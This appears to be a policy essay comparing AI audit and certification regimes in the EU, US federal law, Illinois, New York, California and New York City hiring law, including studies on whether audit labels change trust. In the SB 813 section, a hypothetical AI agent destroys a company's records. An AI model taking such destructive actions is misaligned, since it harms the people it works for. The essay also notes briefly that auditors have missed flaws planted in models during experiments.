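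*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues that buyers cannot reliably tell trustworthy systems from those whose makers only appear responsible, and that independent certification could give them a signal they can act on. This argument is sensible if bad systems rarely get certified, but it does not show that certification would change anyone's beliefs.

### Whether a label changes anyone's mind

Experiments come closer to measuring changed beliefs, and their results conflict. For *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues surveyed 302 people about their trust in AI in low-stakes and high-stakes scenarios, with a certification label in mind. The label significantly increased both trust and willingness to use the AI, especially when the stakes were high. However, the participants were judging imaginary systems and risked nothing by trusting the wrong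 one.

Other studies have found no effect. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) cites a 2024 experiment in which AI certification labels did not change trust, and a 2008 study of labels with the same result, possibly because participants did not know what the label meant. It also describes a "trust tipping point" from 2020 research. Labels increased trust in systems that seemed fairly untrustworthy, but added nothing once a system seemed trustworthy enough. If that holds for AI, an experiment could find a large effect or none depending on the system it used.

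What people say may also differ from what they do. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* concerns software that invests people's money and is mathematically guaranteed to follow certain rules. The question in its subtitle is whether such a guarantee is "irrelevant for subjective end-user trust, yet decisive for investment behavior". People might invest more after reading about the guarantee without reporting more trust. That would probably satisfy a developer, but someone studying a public dispute shouldn't take it as agreement that the product is safe, since people use many products they distrust.

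None of these studies followed people who already objected to a particular system and then read an independent audit of it. An average for the whole public could misrepresent such people. In a survey of only the two imaginary readers from the start of this section, the average estimated probability of a flaw would drop from 50% to 33%. This would make the audit look successful even though the reader who had objected would still think the system was more likely than not to be flawed.

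A better experiment would record what people believe about a real product, and how strongly, before showing them anything. The researchers could then randomly give them a favourable audit report, an unfavourable one or none, and vary whether the developer or a public body had chosen the auditor. Weeks later they could ask about those beliefs again and offer participants a real choice, such as whether to let the product handle their email. They would need to report the results separately for people who were initially opposed. They should also include a product with a known flaw that the audit missed, because if a favourable report increases trust in that product too, it has made people easier to mislead.

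## What the law makes of an audit's findings

A law can give an audit consequences even if the report convinces nobody. Suppose an auditor finds that a developer skipped a safety test it had promised to run before every release. What happens next depends on which of four legal effects the audit has:

- Information only: someone publishes the finding, and customers, investors and journalists react as they choose.
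- A condition of sale or use: the developer may not sell the product until it passes. The European Union's AI Act will require a check of this sort for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, although in most cases the maker may do the check itself.
- Protection from liability: a clean audit would have given the developer a full or partial defence against lawsuits, and the finding takes that defence away.
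- Grounds for an order or fine: a regulator can use the finding to make the developer change its practices, withdraw the model or pay a penalty.

The table compares the main European and American rules.

| Rules | Who starts the check | What the checker can see | Who sees the result | What can follow from a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | The European Commission | The model, and its source code if the Commission asks | The Commission, with no duty to publish | Required changes, withdrawal, fines |
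| EU Digital Services Act (very large platforms) | The platform, every year | All relevant data and premises | The Commission, then the public with redactions | A written response from the platform, possibly a fine |
| US executive order of June 2026 | The developer, by volunteering | The model before wider release | The government | No power under the order to block the release |
| Illinois SB 315 (largest AI developers) | The developer, every year from 2028 | All materials reasonably necessary | The state and the public, with redactions | Possibly a fine |
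| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | The developer, if it wants to | Whatever the developer agrees to show | The developer | Nothing directly, though a court may consider the audit |
| New York City Local Law 144 (hiring tools) | The employer, every year | Data on whom the tool selects | The public, in summary | Nothing directly |

### Europe's power to examine a model

Of all these rules, the AI Act gives the strongest power to get an answer, but only to the European Commission. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce Article 92, which lets its AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task). The Office may do this if the developer's documents don't show whether the model complies with the Act, or to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU. The Commission can appoint independent experts, and can demand access to the model through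 an interface or other technical means, including source code.

A developer that refuses to let the European Commission evaluate its model risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the evaluation raises a serious and well-founded concern, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also make the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

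Such a power would have helped in the dispute over Fable 5, because an expert appointed under Article 92 could have demanded access to Mythos 5 and compared the two models. But the procedure would probably have taken much longer than the one day in which the US government acted, because the AI Office has to consult a board of member states first.

Other objectors can only try to persuade the Commission to act. A panel of independent scientists can send it a formal alert, and a company that builds products on a model can complain about the model's developer. A campaign group has no formal route. The public may never read the evaluation, because the Act protects trade secrets and doesn't require publication. It is too early to judge how the Commission will use the power.

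### Yearly audits of large platforms

Europe has more experience with the Digital Services Act, which applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each must pay for a yearly independent audit of whether it meets its legal duties. These duties include assessing and reducing the risks its recommendation system creates, for example to children.

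The auditor's conclusion on each duty is positive, positive with comments, or negative. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. A reader who sees only a negative overall opinion therefore cannot tell whether the platform failed to protect children or kept an incomplete database of advertisements.

Some duties are also hard to audit because the law does not define them precisely. It requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against risks, and an auditor needs a standard for judging whether a platform's measures are effective enough. If the auditor uses the platform's own standard, the audit shows little more than that the platform met that standard.

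The first reports came out in late 2024, and some auditors declined to give a conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating. This is understandable, since a conclusion could contradict the regulator or give it evidence against the auditor's client. But objectors most needed conclusions on those duties, because they were the ones in dispute.

The European Commission does not seem to have needed the audits to start its early cases under the Digital Services Act. It opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta in the first half of 2024, before the first audits were due. It issued preliminary findings against X by July 2024. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, the first fine under the act, over misleading blue check marks, the advertising database and researchers' access to data. The audits may have contributed evidence after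 the X case began.

A platform whose audit report is not fully positive has one month to adopt the auditor's recommendations or explain in writing why it won't. This at least forces the platform to take a position that the Commission can later use against it.

### Voluntary testing in Washington

The US federal government has avoided making audits compulsory. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (The White House, 2026), which opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before wider release (Washington Examiner, *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*, 2026). The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the order expressly disclaims any authority to create a licensing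 or preclearance requirement. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order.

The government's tests measure hacking ability. According to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), agencies must develop classified benchmarks and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models exceed it. Because the benchmarks are classified, outsiders can't check whether they are a suitable test of the claim in dispute.

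Under the order alone, a developer could receive a bad result and release the model anyway. But ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers against Fable 5. A developer that volunteers a model for testing must therefore consider that another part of the government may act on the result under a different law. That possibility gives officials considerable influence over a formally voluntary programme and may discourage developers from volunteering.

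The White House Accord, in which six companies agreed in September 2026 to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, is voluntary too. It does not provide for a fine if a signatory never hires an auditor. The accord might conceivably have an indirect legal effect, however. US consumer law prohibits deceptive business claims, so a company that told customers about an audit that never took place could be liable.

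### An audit duty in Illinois

Illinois went further on 6 July 2026, when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models. From 2028, a developer needs a yearly audit if it has trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and has annual revenue above $500 million.

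The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as enacted, gives the auditor a legal right to the necessary documents, whereas evaluators elsewhere in the United States have to negotiate for access. It also lets the developer require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and forbid notes and copies. These restrictions protect secrets, but an auditor without notes will find it harder to defend a finding that the developer later disputes.

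The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its duties under one section of the act. The most important duty is to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. As *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, puts it, the audits confirm that companies comply with their own standards. If a developer promises in its framework to test before each release whether the model can help with biological weapons, the auditor can establish that the developer ran the test. The developer could still pass with a poor test if it hadn't promised a better one.

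The act also covers only some harms. A catastrophic risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Parents who fear that a chatbot encourages self-harm could learn nothing about that risk from a favourable Illinois audit.

The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and must describe why it redacted anything. State officials can demand the report too, but the developer may redact their copy for the same reasons. (The act also exempts any unredacted audit report in officials' possession from public records requests, so its drafters evidently expected officials to obtain one sometimes.)

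A developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its own framework or makes a materially false statement about following it. The attorney general can sue over either, and would presumably use the audit as evidence, but a bad report does not automatically lead to a penalty. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, $1 million is about 26 minutes of revenue, while the EU's limit of 3% of annual revenue would allow a fine of $600 million. The penalty section does not let the state withdraw a model, and private citizens cannot sue under the act.

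The act doesn't provide for an extra audit when a dispute breaks out, so someone who raises an objection may also hear nothing until the next yearly report. Employees may still be afraid to speak to the auditor, because the act protects safety staff who report serious dangers to state or federal officials, or to certain people inside the company, but not those who report them to the auditor.

Developers may comply with some federal laws instead of the Illinois law, but only if those laws require equivalent independent audits, so a weaker federal reporting rule would not qualify.

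### New York and California stop short

New York considered a similar duty for its RAISE Act but dropped it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) listed a yearly independent audit among the law's requirements in December 2025, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that an earlier amendment had removed it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

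Instead of hiring auditors, large developers will file disclosure statements every two years and help pay for a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. This office and the attorney general can both enforce parts of the act, according to the law firm Davis Polk. However, they will depend largely on what developers tell them. The department can consider additional reporting requirements, but this probably would not let it bring back the audits.

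California enacted two laws about auditors on 9 September 2026, but neither requires developers to hire one. Under SB 813, the state will designate "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks, and must, by 2028, set the rules for choosing them. The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary. An earlier version, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed, included a new state commission and audits against "an advanced safety standard", but the final law omits both.

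The law has a modest effect on lawsuits. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the fact that someone performed an audit to the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case about harm from an AI system. Suppose a company sues because an AI agent destroyed its records. The developer can tell the court that a designated organisation audited the agent, and the jury can give this some weight. The company can reply that the audit never tested the agent's ability to delete files. If the audit had given the developer full legal protection, the case might have ended before the company could make that reply.

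The clause refers only to an audit having taken place, not to the auditor's findings. The ordinary rules of evidence presumably determine whether a jury hears those findings. The plaintiff can also use the lawsuit to demand internal documents, which may reveal more than the auditor saw.

This is much weaker than the arrangement Andrew Freedman of Fathom supports, in which certified developers would get partial protection from liability. As a result, developers will have less reason to pay for an audit. But letting a clean report decide a case would be risky, because auditors have often missed planted flaws in experiments. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would have protected developers for doing even less. It would have shielded them from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly,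 as long as they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Its synopsis mentions no outside audit.

California's other law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From 2029, anyone who sells or conducts an audit of the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law must first join a public register. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the auditor must describe any material gaps in access or evidence, which would help a reader judge a clean result. But the auditor gives the report to the audited company, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it, so an objector might know that a registered auditor had examined a system but never learn the conclusion.

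The register lets the public report an auditor's misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor who breaks the rules. But people who can't read the audit report will struggle to notice misconduct, so most complaints will probably come from clients or the auditors' own staff.

### A hiring law that produced few audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires audits but leaves companies to decide whether it applies to them. Since July 2023, employers in the city who use certain automated tools to choose among job candidates have needed an independent bias audit from the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool.

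The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 40% of men and 28% of women, the ratio for women is 28/40, or 0.70. Under a common rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.80 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 requires an audit but sets no minimum ratio, so the employer may keep using the tool as long as it publishes the result.

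For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for these audits. They found 18 audits, published by fewer than 5% of the employers, and 13 notices to candidates.

The other 373 may not have broken the law, which covers only tools that replace human judgement or substantially assist it, a condition the city's rules define narrowly. An employer can decide that its managers make the real decision and that it therefore needs no audit. Outsiders can't see how managers use the tool, so they can't tell an employer with no duty to audit from one that is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

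Employers may also have had reason not to publish their audit results. The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, although each day of use can count as a separate violation. An employer with a bad ratio might well risk the fine rather than publish figures that rejected candidates could use in a discrimination lawsuit.

The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible city department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. Candidates are unlikely to complain about software if they don't know it rejected them. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about such tools to the city's helpline, operators failed to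 direct 75% of the calls to the right department.

Illinois will probably avoid some of these problems. Its audit requirement covers only a few companies, based on their revenue and computing power, which are easier to establish than how much a manager relies on a score. The attorney general could check in an afternoon whether each company had published an audit, though assessing the quality of the audits would take much longer.

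### Government vetting and private audits

Some people think the state should examine powerful models itself and keep unsafe ones off the market, much as the US Food and Drug Administration must approve a new drug before anyone can sell it. A government can compel access and act on what it finds. It can also use classified knowledge of how foreign states attack computer systems, which it could share with few private firms. Officials tested Fable 5, let it go on sale and restricted it three days later. Mandatory approval would have forced them to take a position before its release.

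Prior approval might not have prevented that dispute, since the testers had not reported Amazon's technique before the launch. Officials would then have had to explain why they had approved the model. Knowing this, they might have delayed it for months, because the public tends to blame a regulator more for allowing a disaster than for holding up a useful product.

Government vetting can also be less independent than it sounds. The US aviation regulator delegated much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees before two crashes of the plane killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Regulators delegate partly because they lack enough experts. In their study of public and private auditing, Stein and colleagues estimated that public bodies might need hundreds of staff to audit advanced AI in a jurisdiction as large as the EU or the United States.

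The most serious difficulty arises when the government is both the auditor and the objector. If it rejects a model based on classified tests, the developer can't examine the evidence and the public can't tell a real danger from a political grudge. Private auditors seem better in such cases. They can also recruit specialists more easily, and a foreign government might accept their report when it would dismiss one from the US government.

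Private auditors cannot force a company to give them access to its records, and a firm that the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. Under Local Law 144, private audits did little for job candidates when hardly anyone checked whether employers had obtained them. Supporters of private audits can fairly reply that these are faults in how governments set up the market, and that a law can give auditors access and take the choice of auditor away from the company.

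The EU's arrangement for general-purpose models combines the two approaches fairly well. The Commission can compel access and act on the result, while experts from outside both the Commission and the developer do the testing. This seems practical for a few dozen powerful models, but it would not be for every employer with a hiring tool. Private audits with frequent spot checks by the city would be more realistic for those employers.

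If the government is the objector, a court could appoint the expert instead. California judges have this power in civil cases, so the judge in the state's lawsuit against OpenAI could choose someone to examine the company's safeguards. METR and Redwood had no mandate to assess those. Judges may be less willing to do this when the government cites national security. In the TikTok case, the appeals court declined to look into whether Oracle's inspection would have worked.
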